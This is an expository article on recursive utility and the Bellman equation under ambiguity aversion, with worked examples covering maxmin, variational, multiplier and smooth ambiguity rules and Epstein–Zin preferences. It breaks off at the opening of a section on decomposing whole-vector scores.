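# Recursive utility and the Bellman equation under ambiguity-averse and robust objectives

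## What are a terminal payoff vector, a continuation value and a Bellman equation?

Recursive utility scores plans that unfold over several periods under uncertainty. The calculation starts from the final payoffs, steps back one stage, replaces everything that could still happen from there with a single number, and repeats this until it reaches the present. A Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, relates the number at one stage to the numbers at the next. Its applications include aircraft control, ship routing, monetary policy and pricing (Sargent and Stachurski, 2024, *Dynamic Programming*).

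Working backwards is easy to justify when the probabilities are known and the decision maker wants the highest average payoff, because it gives the same answer as comparing complete plans. It is harder to justify when nobody knows the right probabilities and the decision maker wants protection against bad ones, because only some cautious ways of scoring a plan allow backward calculation.

### Trees, strategies and payoff vectors

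Such a problem is usually drawn as a decision tree, which branches from left to right in the order that things happen. At a decision node the decision maker picks the next branch, at a chance node an event determines it, and every path ends in a payoff. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, use the example of a walk in the Lake District. It may rain tomorrow. The walker can take a waterproof or leave it at home, and can first buy a newspaper with a weather forecast. A dry walk without the waterproof is worth 20, a dry walk with it 15, a wet walk with it 10 and a wet walk without it 5. Suppose buying the newspaper lowers each payoff by 1. These figures are utilities, which measure how much each outcome matters to the walker and already include any dislike of taking chances.

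A terminal state is an endpoint of the tree, viewed as a record of everything chance has settled. There are four here, since the forecast is for rain or dry weather and the day then turns out wet or dry. Information narrows these states down along the way. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, attach to every subtree the event that has happened by the time the decision maker gets there. All four states are possible at the start, two remain after the forecast, and only one remains after the walk. A walker who skips the newspaper has to decide about the waterproof while all four are still possible.

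A strategy is a complete plan that names an action at every decision point. The walker faces four such points (whether to buy the paper, and what to do about the waterproof after a rain forecast, after a dry forecast and with no forecast), each with two options, which makes sixteen plans. Many of these differ only in what the walker would do at a point that their own earlier choice rules out. Drop those duplicates and six are left:

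| Strategy | Rain forecast, wet | Rain forecast, dry | Dry forecast, wet | Dry forecast, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paper, take waterproof | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| No paper, leave waterproof | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Buy paper, always take it | 9 | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| Buy paper, never take it | 4 | 19 | 4 | 19 |
| Buy paper, follow forecast | 9 | 14 | 4 | 19 |
| Buy paper, do the opposite | 4 | 19 | 9 | 14 |

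Each row is a payoff vector, the list of final payoffs that a strategy yields, one for each terminal state. The same construction works in any finite tree. A strategy settles every decision in advance, so only chance is left to determine the path, and the path then determines the gain, as Jaffray (2013) points out in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*. Choosing a strategy therefore means choosing one vector from a finite list. The list doesn't depend on probabilities, so it stays the same however the decision maker treats uncertainty. The construction assumes, as Huntley and Troffaes make explicit, that decisions do not influence events, for example that carrying a waterproof does not affect whether it rains.

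### Working backwards with known probabilities

A smaller example, with no decisions, shows just the arithmetic. Suppose something moves up or down twice, and each move is up with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The payoff is 8 after up and up, 4 after up and down, 0 after down and up, and 6 after down and down, so the payoff vector is (8, 4, 0, 6).

One way to score this vector is to average all four payoffs at once. Each terminal state has probability 1/4, so the average is (8 + 4 + 0 + 6)/4 = 4.5. The other way is to start from the second move. After a first move up, the payoff is 8 or 4 with equal probability, so the average is 6. After a first move down, it is 0 or 6 with equal probability, so the average is 3. The numbers 6 and 3 are continuation values. A continuation value is the number assigned at a point in the tree to everything that can still happen from there. At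 the start, 6 and 3 are equally likely, and their average is again 4.5.

The agreement is an instance of the law of iterated expectations. Write $f(s)$ for the payoff in terminal state $s$, and let $A_1, A_2, \dots$ be the events that the decision maker can learn at the first stage, exactly one of which will happen. Then

$$\sum_s P(s)\,f(s) \;=\; \sum_j P(A_j)\left(\sum_{s \in A_j} P(s \mid A_j)\,f(s)\right).$$

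By the definition of conditional probability, $P(s \mid A_j) = P(s)/P(A_j)$, so $P(A_j)$ cancels and the right-hand side is the left-hand side with its terms grouped. The expression in the large brackets is the continuation value at $A_j$. With more stages, the same step applies again inside the brackets.

Jaffray notes that the continuation value at $A_j$ in this formula depends only on payoffs in states that are still possible there, a property he calls separability. In the example, the 6 after a move up would stay a 6 if the payoffs after a move down were a thousand times larger. If the decision maker updates probabilities by Bayes' rule, expected utility also has dynamic consistency, meaning that a strategy judged best at the start is still judged best at every later point it reaches. Separability and dynamic consistency together justify solving a tree from the back.

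### Adding decisions

When the tree contains decisions, the backward calculation alternates between averaging and choosing. In the walker example, Huntley and Troffaes use a probability of 0.6 that the paper forecasts rain, 0.7 that rain follows a rain forecast, and 0.2 that rain follows a dry forecast. After a rain forecast, taking the waterproof gives 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 14 = 10.5 and leaving it gives 8.5, so the walker takes it and the continuation value is 10.5. After a dry forecast, taking it gives 13 and leaving it gives 16, so the continuation value is 16. Buying the paper is then worth 0.6 × 10.5 + 0.4 × 16 = 12.7. Without the paper, taking the waterproof and leaving it are both worth 12.5. The walker should therefore buy the paper, and would do so at any price up to 1.2.

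The six rows of the table average 12.5, 12.5, 11.5, 11.5, 12.7 and 10.3. Buying the paper and following it is again the best strategy, at 12.7.

This result does not depend on the particular numbers. The walker can choose what to do after a rain forecast independently of what they do after a dry one. The score of a plan that buys the paper is 0.6 times its value after a rain forecast plus 0.4 times its value after a dry forecast. Both weights are positive, so raising either value raises the score. A plan that buys the paper therefore has the highest score among such plans exactly when its response to each forecast is the best one for that forecast. This equivalence fails if one forecast has zero probability, because a plan with a foolish response to that forecast could still tie for the best score in the full list, whereas backward calculation would rule it out.

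The general formula for a problem with periods $t = 0, 1, \dots, T$ is the finite-horizon Bellman equation:

$$V_t(x) = \max_{a \in A(x)} \left\{ r_t(x,a) + \beta \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x, a)\, V_{t+1}(x') \right\}, \qquad V_T(x) = g(x).$$

Here $x$ is the current state, $A(x)$ is the set of actions available in it, $r_t(x,a)$ is the immediate payoff, $\beta$ is a discount factor that shrinks later payoffs, $p(x' \mid x,a)$ is the probability of moving to $x'$, and $g(x)$ is the final payoff. For the walker, $r_t$ is zero and $\beta$ is 1, because all the payoffs come at the ends of the tree. The equation also lets actions change the probabilities, which the list of payoff vectors did not.

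Sargent and Stachurski introduce the equation through a job seeker. In each period an unemployed worker gets a wage offer $w$ and either accepts it for good or turns it down, collects unemployment compensation $c$ and waits for a fresh offer. In the last period the best the worker can get is $v_2(w) = \max\{c, w\}$. One period earlier it is

$$v_1(w) = \max\left\{ w + \beta w,\;\; c + \beta \sum_{w'} v_2(w')\,\varphi(w') \right\},$$

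where $\varphi(w')$ is the probability of the offer $w'$. Suppose that offers are 10, 20 or 30 with equal chances, that compensation is 12 and that $\beta$ is 0.9. Then $v_2$ is 12, 20 or 30, with an average of about 20.7, and turning down an offer in the middle period is worth 12 + 0.9 × 20.7, or about 30.6. Accepting is worth 1.9 times the wage, so the worker should hold out for anything above 16.1. Add a third period in front, and the same calculation with $v_1$ in place of $v_2$ lifts that threshold to 18.3, since there is now more time in which a good offer can turn up. At no point does the worker have to think about more than two periods together. (Sargent and Stachurski reserve the term "continuation value" for the worth of turning the offer down. The broader sense, the value of everything still to come from a given point, is the one that the literature on recursive utility needs.)

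### What the equation saves

The alternative to the Bellman equation is to list every strategy and score each one. That is fine for six strategies, but the number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of decision points, which itself grows quickly with the number of periods. With five coin tosses and a choice between two actions before each, a plan has to name an action for each of the 31 sequences of tosses that can precede a choice. That gives 2³¹ plans, a little over two billion, each with a payoff vector of 32 entries. The full tree has only 341 decision nodes, and working backwards takes one comparison at each.

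Fargier, Jeantet and Spanjaard recall in *Resolute Choice in Sequential Decision Problems with Multiple Priors* that the effort of rolling back a tree with known probabilities grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. Rolling back saves work even in small problems. In an example with four strategies from *A New Pruning Method for Solving Decision Trees and Game Trees* (2013), scoring every strategy takes 63 arithmetic operations, while rolling back takes 23 once identical subtrees have been merged.

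A Bellman equation reduces the number of strategies to compare, but it still needs a value for every state. Sargent and Stachurski give the example of a bookseller who stocks between 0 and 10 copies of each of 100 titles. Each possible inventory is a state, so there are 11¹⁰⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the known universe.

The same method can also work for objectives other than expected payoffs. Light (2024), in *A Course in Dynamic Optimization*, gives an example without probabilities, in which an amount $a$ is divided into $n$ non-negative parts to make their product as large as possible. If $v_n(a)$ is the largest product, then $v_n(a) = \max_{0 \le y \le a} y \cdot v_{n-1}(a-y)$, because whatever the first part $y$ is, the rest should be divided to make the product of the remaining parts as large as possible. This works because $y$ is non-negative, so a larger product of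 the remaining parts never makes the total product smaller.

### When the probabilities are in doubt

In economics, a decision maker faces risk when they know the probabilities, as with a fair coin, and ambiguity when they are unsure which probabilities are right. The economist Daniel Ellsberg argued that many sensible people facing ambiguity do not settle on a best guess of the probabilities and then maximise expected utility, so the distinction affects their choices.

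In his best-known example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black to win 100 dollars. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, because yellow wins in either bet.

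Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described such behaviour as deliberate and orderly, and thought that people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates. His evidence was informal, since he put the bets to economists and statisticians as hypothetical questions. Some of them stuck to their choices after he had explained the conflict, and a minority preferred the ambiguous bets. Laboratory experiments from the mid-1960s onwards found the majority pattern often enough that it is hard to dismiss as a mistake.

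One natural response is to replace the single probability distribution with a prior set, the set of all distributions that the decision maker takes into account. For the urn, it contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. A cautious person might then score each bet by its lowest expected payoff over the set, a rule that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized in 1989. Fargier and colleagues calculate the scores for a prize of 1. Red scores 1/3 and black 0, while "black or yellow" scores 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3, which matches most people's preferences.

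A certainty equivalent is a rule that turns an uncertain payoff into one sure payoff. It must be monotone, meaning that raising some of the payoffs never lowers the result, and it must leave a payoff that is the same in every state unchanged. The ordinary average, the minimum, and the midpoint between the best and worst payoffs are all certainty equivalents.

The minimum of (8, 4, 0, 6) is 0. Working backwards gives 4 after a move up, 0 after a move down, and 0 at the start, so both methods give the same value. The midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs is 4 when calculated on the whole vector. Calculated step by step, it is 6 after a move up and 3 after a move down, which gives 4.5 at the start. Somebody offered 4.2 for certain instead of the gamble would therefore accept it on the first calculation and refuse it on the second, though the payoffs are the same and the rule is apparently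 the same too. The results differ because the stepwise calculation also uses the payoffs of 4 and 6, while the calculation on the whole vector uses only 8 and 0.

The two conditions in the definition of a certainty equivalent therefore don't guarantee that a score can be computed backwards. Expected utility can be, because of the law of iterated expectations, and so can the minimum, because the smallest of several minima is the overall minimum. Which other ways of scoring whole payoff vectors can be computed one step at a time?

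## How are recursive utilities built when probabilities are in doubt?

The surest way to get a score that works one step at a time is to define it that way. For example, someone whose objective is the stage-by-stage midpoint scores the two-move gamble at 4.5. Economists call such an objective a recursive utility. Whether some rule for whole payoff vectors would give the same scores is a separate question.

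### The two parts of the recursion

A recursive utility has two parts. The one-step certainty equivalent takes the values that could come up next period and turns them into one sure value. The aggregator then combines that sure value with today's payoff. The calculation starts from the terminal payoffs:

$$V_T(x) = g(x), \qquad V_t(x) = W\big(r_t(x),\; M_x(V_{t+1})\big).$$

Here $M_x$ is the one-step certainty equivalent in state $x$, $V_{t+1}$ lists the values of the states that can follow, and $W$ is the aggregator. The only general requirement on $W$ is that a higher future value never lowers the result. If $M_x$ is the ordinary average and $W(r, m) = r + \beta m$, this is the expected-payoff recursion of the previous section with the strategy held fixed. In the two-move example, no payoff arrives before the end and there is no discounting, so $W(r, m) = m$ and the value before each move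 is the certainty equivalent of the values that can follow.

The additive aggregator is the usual choice, but Sargent and Stachurski list several others. The Leontief aggregator, $\min\{r, \beta m\}$, values a plan by its worst part. The Uzawa aggregator, $r + b(x)m$, lets the discount factor vary with the state, which is useful for modelling households whose patience fluctuates.

### From Koopmans to Epstein and Zin

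The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960) began with no uncertainty at all. He considered a stream of consumption $c_0, c_1, c_2, \dots$ and asked when its value depends only on today's consumption and the value of the rest:

$$U(c_0, c_1, c_2, \dots) = W\big(c_0,\; U(c_1, c_2, \dots)\big).$$

This holds when the ranking of possible futures does not depend on the person's consumption today or on the date. The discounted sum $\sum_t \beta^t u(c_t)$ is a special case. Sargent and Stachurski recall that Paul Samuelson, who did much to popularise the discounted sum, thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people follow it.

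David Kreps and Evan Porteus (1978) brought in chance. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, writes a common form of their recursion as

$$V_t = u(c_t) + \beta\,\phi^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}\,\phi(V_{t+1})\big),$$

where $\phi$ is an increasing function. The calculation bends each possible future value with $\phi$, averages the results, and then undoes the bending. Suppose that $\phi$ is the square root and that tomorrow's value is 0 or 16 with equal chances. The square roots are 0 and 4, their average is 2, and undoing the square root gives 4. The plain average is 8. A straight-line $\phi$ gives the plain average back, and a more sharply curved one gives a lower number.

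In a discounted sum, the curvature of $u$ determines both how much a person dislikes consumption that varies between outcomes and how much they dislike consumption that varies between dates. Having both $u$ and $\phi$ allows these two attitudes to differ. Somebody might refuse every gamble and still be happy to live frugally for ten years in order to travel for one.

Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin (1989) gave this separation the form that most applied work now uses:

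$$V_t = \Big[(1-\beta)\,c_t^{\rho} + \beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,V_{t+1}^{\alpha}\big)^{\rho/\alpha}\Big]^{1/\rho}.$$

The certainty equivalent is $(\mathbb{E}V_{t+1}^{\alpha})^{1/\alpha}$, and the coefficient of relative risk aversion is $1-\alpha$. The parameter $\rho$ in the aggregator determines the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, $1/(1-\rho)$, which measures how readily the person shifts consumption between dates when the relative price of later consumption changes.

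Suppose someone consumes 20 today and either 5 or 20 tomorrow, with equal chances, and that $\beta$ is 1/2. With $\alpha = 1$ the person is neutral towards risk, and tomorrow's consumption is worth 12.5. With $\alpha = -1$ it is worth 8. If $\alpha$ stays at $-1$ and $\rho = 1$, the person doesn't mind unevenness over time, and the whole plan is worth the average of 20 and 8, which is 14. With $\rho = -1$ the plan is worth only 11.4. Changing $\rho$ does not affect the 8, and changing $\alpha$ does not affect the value of any plan without uncertainty.

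If $\alpha = \rho$, raising both sides of the formula to the power $\rho$ turns it back into discounted expected utility, where one number fixes attitudes to both risk and substitution over time. Sargent and Stachurski cite a meta-analysis that suggests an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of about 0.5, which means $\rho = -1$. Under discounted expected utility, the coefficient of relative risk aversion would then have to be 2, even if people's choices between gambles suggested another value. Models of asset prices in particular rely on the Epstein–Zin form because setting the two parameters separately brings their results closer to the data.

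### Four rules for doubtful probabilities

All of these formulas contain an expectation under one known distribution. To allow for ambiguity, one replaces the certainty equivalent and keeps the rest of the recursion. The literature mostly uses four replacements, and the two-move example shows how they differ. The payoff vector is still (8, 4, 0, 6), but the probability $p$ of an up move is now in doubt. We assume for now that the decision maker learns nothing about the second move from the first. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, compare this to drawing one ball from a new Ellsberg urn in every period.

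**Maxmin.** The one-step version of the rule from the previous section is

$$M(V) = \min_{p \in P}\, \mathbb{E}_p[V],$$

where $P$ is the set of one-step probabilities that the decision maker admits. Let $P$ contain every $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6. After an up move the remaining payoffs are 8 and 4, the worst admitted probability is 0.4, and the value is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6. After a down move an up move would be bad news, so the worst probability is 0.6 and the value is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. At the start the values 5.6 and 2.4 are in prospect, the worst probability is 0.4 again, and the score is 3.68. The worst probability thus changes from point to point in the tree.

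In Siniscalchi's (2011) *Recursive Vector Expected Utility*, the decision maker computes a cautious score by taking the expected value under a baseline distribution and subtracting an adjustment for exposure to ambiguity. If the baseline is 1/2 and the adjustment is a tenth of the gap between the two possible values, the scores in the example are again 5.6, 2.4 and 3.68. With only two possible moves, using this adjustment is equivalent to using the range of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6.

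**Variational.** A sharp boundary at 0.4 can look arbitrary, since 0.41 counts in full and 0.39 not at all. Variational preferences, which Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced in 2006, replace the boundary with a cost:

$$M(V) = \min_{p}\,\big\{\mathbb{E}_p[V] + c(p)\big\}.$$

The decision maker considers every distribution $p$ but adds a penalty $c(p)$ for implausible ones. In Marinacci and colleagues' formulation, the penalty is convex and its lowest value is zero. Maxmin is the case where the penalty is zero inside $P$ and infinite outside it.

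For example, if $c(p) = 20(p - 1/2)^2$, the decision maker minimises $4 + 4p + 20(p - 1/2)^2$ after an up move. The minimum is at $p = 0.4$, and the value is 5.6 plus a penalty of 0.2, or 5.8. After a down move the stakes are larger, which under this rule pushes the minimising probability further from 1/2, to 0.65, and the value is 2.55. The score at the start is 4.04.

**Multiplier.** Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent took a specific cost from control engineering. Given a reference distribution $q$, the cost is $\theta$ times the relative entropy $R(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, a measure of how far $p$ lies from $q$. With this cost the minimum has a closed formula:

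$$M(V) = \min_p \big\{\mathbb{E}_p[V] + \theta R(p\,\|\,q)\big\} = -\theta \ln \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-V/\theta}\big].$$

To see why, let $Z = \mathbb{E}_q[e^{-V/\theta}]$ and let $p^*$ be the distribution with $p^*_i = q_i e^{-V_i/\theta}/Z$. Writing out the logarithms gives, for every $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[V] + \theta R(p\,\|\,q) = \theta R(p\,\|\,p^*) - \theta \ln Z.$$

Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $p^*$ attains the minimum, $-\theta \ln Z$. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, call the step from $q$ to $p^*$ exponential tilting because it shifts weight towards outcomes with low values.

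With $q = 1/2$ and a penalty $\theta = 4$, the value is 5.52 after an up move, 1.97 after a down move and 3.36 at the start. After an up move, $p^*$ gives another up move a probability of 0.27. The expected payoff under $p^*$ is then 5.08, and the penalty adds 0.44. After a down move, $p^*$ gives an up move a probability of 0.82. The rule approaches the plain average as $\theta$ becomes very large and the minimum as $\theta$ approaches zero. For $\theta$ in between, Sargent and Stachurski give an exact result for normally distributed values, which in this notation is the mean minus the variance divided by $2\theta$. This formula is also a rough guide for the example, where the mean of 6 and variance of 4 after an up move give 5.5.

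The closed formula is also a Kreps–Porteus rule with $\phi(x) = -e^{-x/\theta}$. So someone who is certain of $q$ and strongly averse to risk makes the same choices as someone who is risk neutral and suspects that $q$ is wrong. If $q$ stays fixed, we cannot distinguish the two by their choices. Stanca proves more generally that a broad class of Kreps–Porteus rules, including Epstein–Zin with $\alpha \le \rho$ and $0 < \rho < 1$, can be rewritten as a minimum over distributions with a penalty for distance from the reference.

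**Smooth ambiguity.** Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji start from a list of candidate models, with a weight $\mu_m$ on each:

$$M(V) = \phi^{-1}\Big(\sum_m \mu_m\, \phi\big(\mathbb{E}_m[V]\big)\Big).$$

This is the Kreps–Porteus calculation applied across models. The decision maker takes the ordinary average of outcomes within each model, then applies the curved function $\phi$ to those averages. The curvature of $\phi$ therefore measures dislike of not knowing which model is right, separately from dislike of risk.

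Suppose the models are $p = 0.4$ and $p = 0.6$, equally likely, and $\phi$ is the square root. After an up move, the models' averages are 5.6 and 6.4. The mean of their square roots is 2.448, and squaring it gives a value of 5.99. After a down move, the averages are 3.6 and 2.4, and the value is 2.97. At the start, the models' averages of these two values are 4.18 and 4.78, which give a value of 4.48.

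| One-step rule | Settings | After up | After down | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $p = 0.5$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Maxmin | $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.68 |
| Variational | cost $20(p-1/2)^2$ | 5.8 | 2.55 | 4.04 |
| Multiplier | reference 0.5, penalty 4 | 5.52 | 1.97 | 3.36 |
| Smooth ambiguity | 0.4 or 0.6, square root | 5.99 | 2.97 | 4.48 |

The order of the scores depends on the settings, so we can infer little from it about the rules themselves. The smooth score is barely below the average because the square root is only mildly curved between 4.18 and 4.78. A more sharply curved $\phi$ would lower the smooth score towards the maxmin score of 3.68, but never below, because maxmin already uses the worse model at every point.

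Hansen and Miao show that smooth ambiguity with an exponential $\phi$ is the multiplier penalty applied to the weights on the models, and that the size of the penalty then has to depend on the length of a period. Halving the period halves the difference between the models' one-period forecasts. The deduction for ambiguity grows roughly with the square of that difference, so it falls to a quarter, and with twice as many periods the total deduction halves. The effect of ambiguity aversion therefore vanishes as periods get shorter, unless the penalty shrinks in proportion to their length. The deduction for ordinary risk is proportional to the variance of the shock, which only halves when the period does, so the total stays the same. This means a risk-aversion coefficient estimated on annual data can be used in a monthly model, but an ambiguity coefficient of this kind has to be rescaled first.

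### Why the Bellman equation finds the best strategy

If the decision maker can swap the gamble between 0 and 6 for a sure 2.2 after a down move, the two rules lead to different choices. Under maxmin the gamble is worth 2.4, so they keep it and the score at the start stays at 3.68. Under the multiplier rule it is worth 1.97, so they take the 2.2, and the score at the start rises from 3.36 to 3.52.

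In general, let $h$ be any point in the tree, let $A(h)$ be the actions available there, and let a strategy $\sigma$ name an action $\sigma(h)$ at every point. The score $J_\sigma$ of a strategy equals the terminal payoff at the endpoints, and elsewhere

$$J_\sigma(h) = W\big(h, a, M_{h,a}(J_\sigma)\big) \quad \text{with } a = \sigma(h).$$

The Bellman equation has the same terminal payoffs and puts a maximum in front:

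$$V(h) = \max_{a \in A(h)} W\big(h, a, M_{h,a}(V)\big).$$

The claim is that $V(h)$ is the highest score any strategy can reach from $h$, and that always picking a maximising action reaches it from every point. The proof requires that $M$ is monotone, that $W$ never falls when its last argument rises, and that the maximum exists at every point.

The proof works backwards. At the endpoints $V$ and $J_\sigma$ are equal for every strategy. Suppose that $V \ge J_\sigma$ holds at all points that can follow $h$. Monotonicity of $M$ gives $M_{h,a}(V) \ge M_{h,a}(J_\sigma)$ for the action $a = \sigma(h)$, and the condition on $W$ carries the inequality over to today's value. Since $V(h)$ is a maximum over all actions, it is at least as large as the value of that particular one:

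$$V(h) \;\ge\; W\big(h, a, M_{h,a}(V)\big) \;\ge\; W\big(h, a, M_{h,a}(J_\sigma)\big) = J_\sigma(h).$$

So no strategy gives more than $V(h)$ at $h$ either. Now let $\sigma^*$ pick a maximising action everywhere, and suppose that $J_{\sigma^*} = V$ at all points that can follow $h$. Then both inequalities in the line above become equalities, and $J_{\sigma^*}(h) = V(h)$. Repeating the argument stage by stage extends both results back to the start.

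The proof doesn't use probabilities, convexity or any particular formula for $M$, so it covers all the rules above, as well as rules that few people would call cautious, such as scoring tomorrow by its median. *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences* (Ren and Stachurski, 2020) builds the same monotonicity condition into a very general framework, where a single function of the state, the action and the future values represents the whole right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The third requirement, that maxima exist, always holds when there are finitely many actions. For a continuous choice such as how much to consume, *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) guarantees it by assuming that $W$ and $M$ are continuous and that the set of feasible choices is closed, bounded and varies continuously. An infinite horizon has no last period to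 start from, so the existence of a solution must be proved separately. *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming* (2026) does this for Epstein–Zin and related rules.

The proof shows that the Bellman strategy is a best one, but not that every best strategy is a Bellman strategy. The second claim relies on strict monotonicity. Suppose the one-step rule is the plain minimum, a down move leads to a payoff of 0, and after an up move the decision maker can choose between a sure 4 and a sure 7. Both plans score 0 at the start, so the plan that takes the 4 is tied for best there, even though the Bellman strategy takes the 7, which is better after an up move.

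Strict monotonicity rules out such ties. The certainty equivalent must rise whenever one possible value rises and none falls, and the aggregator must rise with the certainty equivalent. If a strategy then falls short of $V$ at some point it can reach, its score is also below $V$ one stage earlier, and so on back to the start. So every strategy that is best at the start is also best at every later point it can reach. Marinacci and colleagues note the same connection. They use a weak form of dynamic consistency, and the strict form would make their one-step certainty equivalent strictly monotone.

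Maxmin over the range from 0.4 to 0.6 passes the test, because every admitted distribution gives both moves a probability of at least 0.4. It would fail if the range included 0 or 1. The multiplier rule passes as long as the reference distribution gives every outcome a positive probability. The smooth rule passes as long as each outcome is possible under some model with positive weight. The quadratic variational rule passes only for moderate stakes. Once the two possible values are more than 20 apart, the minimising distribution puts no weight on the better one, so improving it further has no effect. The Leontief aggregator can also fail, because when today's payoff is poor, an improvement tomorrow does not raise utility.

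### Caring about when the news arrives

Recursive utilities, unlike discounted expected utility, can depend on when uncertainty resolves. Two plans can pay the same amounts on the same dates with the same probabilities and still get different values because the uncertainty resolves earlier in one of them.

Suppose a person receives 9 in the middle period and then, depending on a fair coin, 0 or 16 in the last period. There is no discounting, and the person cannot act on early news of the result. If the coin is tossed after the middle period, a Kreps–Porteus rule that averages square roots and then squares the average values the last period at 4, for a total of 13. If the coin is tossed before the middle period, the rule applies to the totals, 9 and 25. Their square roots, 3 and 5, average 4, so the value is 16. The expected total is 17 in both cases.

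The gap arises because the square root is less sharply curved at higher values. Tossing the coin early means that the 9 is already part of the total when the curved function is applied, and the same gamble of 0 or 16 does less damage on top of 9 than on top of nothing. Stanca states the exact condition, which goes back to Tomasz Strzalecki (2013). With $A(x) = -\phi''(x)/\phi'(x)$, the usual measure of risk aversion at $x$, a person never prefers later news if and only if

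$$\beta\,A(\beta x + y) \le A(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

For the Epstein–Zin form, *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) states that the person prefers early resolution of uncertainty when relative risk aversion exceeds the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. When the two are equal, the formula is discounted expected utility, and the timing doesn't matter.

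For the multiplier rule, $A$ is $1/\theta$ everywhere, so the person is indifferent to timing without discounting but prefers early news with it. With $\beta = 1/2$ and $\theta = 4$, the same payments score 10.35 if the coin falls late and 11.26 if it falls early. If the coin falls late, the person faces the full gamble between 0 and 16, and the result is then discounted. If it falls early, discounting first shrinks the gamble to 0 or 8, and the multiplier rule subtracts much less for small gambles than for large ones. Maxmin gives both cases the same value as long as the set of one-step probabilities is the same at both dates, because adding a constant to every value, or multiplying every value by $\beta$, changes the minimum in the same way. Smooth ambiguity with a square root gives them different values, though the difference is small in this example (16.96 against 16.92 without discounting).

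A preference for early news can conflict with a preference for variety. Stanca compares a single coin toss that fixes consumption at 1 or 0 in both of two periods with a separate toss for each period. The single toss tells the person everything at once, while separate tosses leave a chance of a better second period after a bad first one. When $\phi$ is the square root and there is no discounting, the single toss scores 0.5 and the separate tosses 0.65, so the person prefers the separate tosses. Stanca proves that, among rules that favour early news at every discount factor, variety is always preferred exactly when $\phi$ is concave and $x A(x)$ never falls as $x$ rises.

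Curiosity or dread may make people willing to pay for information they can't use, but the amount matters. Stanca calculates what share of their wealth Epstein–Zin consumers would give up to remove all persistence from consumption growth, and finds that the parameter values common in finance imply an unreasonably large share. In the Epstein–Zin form, the ratio $\alpha/\rho$ governs both the attitude to risk in future values and the taste for early news, so a modeller who raises risk aversion to match stock prices also changes the taste for early news. Stanca proposes a more flexible $\phi$ that loosens this tie and allows lower risk aversion.

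### When a small state can replace the full history

The Bellman equation above assigns a value to every point in the tree, and so to every history. This repeats work if many histories leave the decision maker facing the same situation with the same preferences, but it is hard to avoid if past consumption has formed habits or past events have changed the decision maker's beliefs.

The smooth ambiguity calculation kept the weights on the two models equal after the first move. If both moves come from the same coin, the weights should change, because an up move is evidence for $p = 0.6$. Bayes' rule raises that model's weight to 0.6 after an up move and lowers it to 0.4 after a down move. The values become 6.07 after an up move and 3.09 after a down move, and the score at the start rises from 4.48 to 4.58. Using Bayes' rule for these weights is an extra assumption. Siniscalchi points out that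 dynamic consistency alone does not imply it in the recursive smooth model, although it does imply Bayesian updating of every prior in recursive maxmin.

The weights depend only on the number of up moves so far, not their order. After ten moves there are 1,024 possible histories but only eleven possible pairs of weights. If future payoffs and available actions don't depend on the order either, a Bellman equation needs only eleven values at that stage.

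Haskell works out how far such compression can go in general. Two histories can share one state if they end in the same physical state, every plan for the future has the same value after either one, and both conditions continue to hold whatever the person consumes and whatever happens next. The last requirement matters because two histories can look alike today and differ tomorrow, for example if one of them created a habit that has no effect until a period later. Haskell proves that a recursion still works when histories are merged this way, and that no coarser summary is enough.

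In one of Haskell's examples, the memory is a single number, the decision maker's confidence, which is a running average of good and bad outcomes so far. The decision maker uses the multiplier rule with a penalty that rises with confidence, so a run of bad luck makes them more cautious about the same gamble. Confidence might take a different value after every history, so the number of states may not fall, but a number between 0 and 1 is easier to approximate on a grid than a growing list of past events.

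Haskell also separates memory that affects the certainty equivalent, such as confidence, from memory that affects the aggregator, such as consumption habits. He calls the first belief and the second taste. When the same memory affects both, observed choices may not reveal whether it is acting through belief or taste.

The compression applies only to preferences. Two people with identical beliefs and tastes may have different budgets now because they spent different amounts in the past. The state must then include the budget too, even though the budget does not affect how either person would rank a given plan.

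## When can a score for whole payoff vectors be broken into one-step scores?

A recursive utility can be computed backwards because it is defined that way. A decision maker may instead prefer to start with a rule that scores whole payoff vectors and then look for a Bellman equation that gives the same scores. Such an equation may not exist, as we saw with the midpoint rule. For the main families of cautious rules, economists have worked out exactly when it does.

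### The equation a score must satisfy

Let $I$ be a certainty equivalent for whole payoff vectors. Let $A_1, \dots, A_k$ again be the possible first-stage events, and write $I_{A_j}(f)$ for the continuation value of the payoff vector $f$ at $A_j$. The score splits if there is a one-step certainty equivalent $M$ with

$$I(f) = M\big(I_{A_1}(f), \dots, I_{A_k}(f)\big) \quad \text{for every payoff vector } f,$$

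and if the continuation values split in the same way at later stages.

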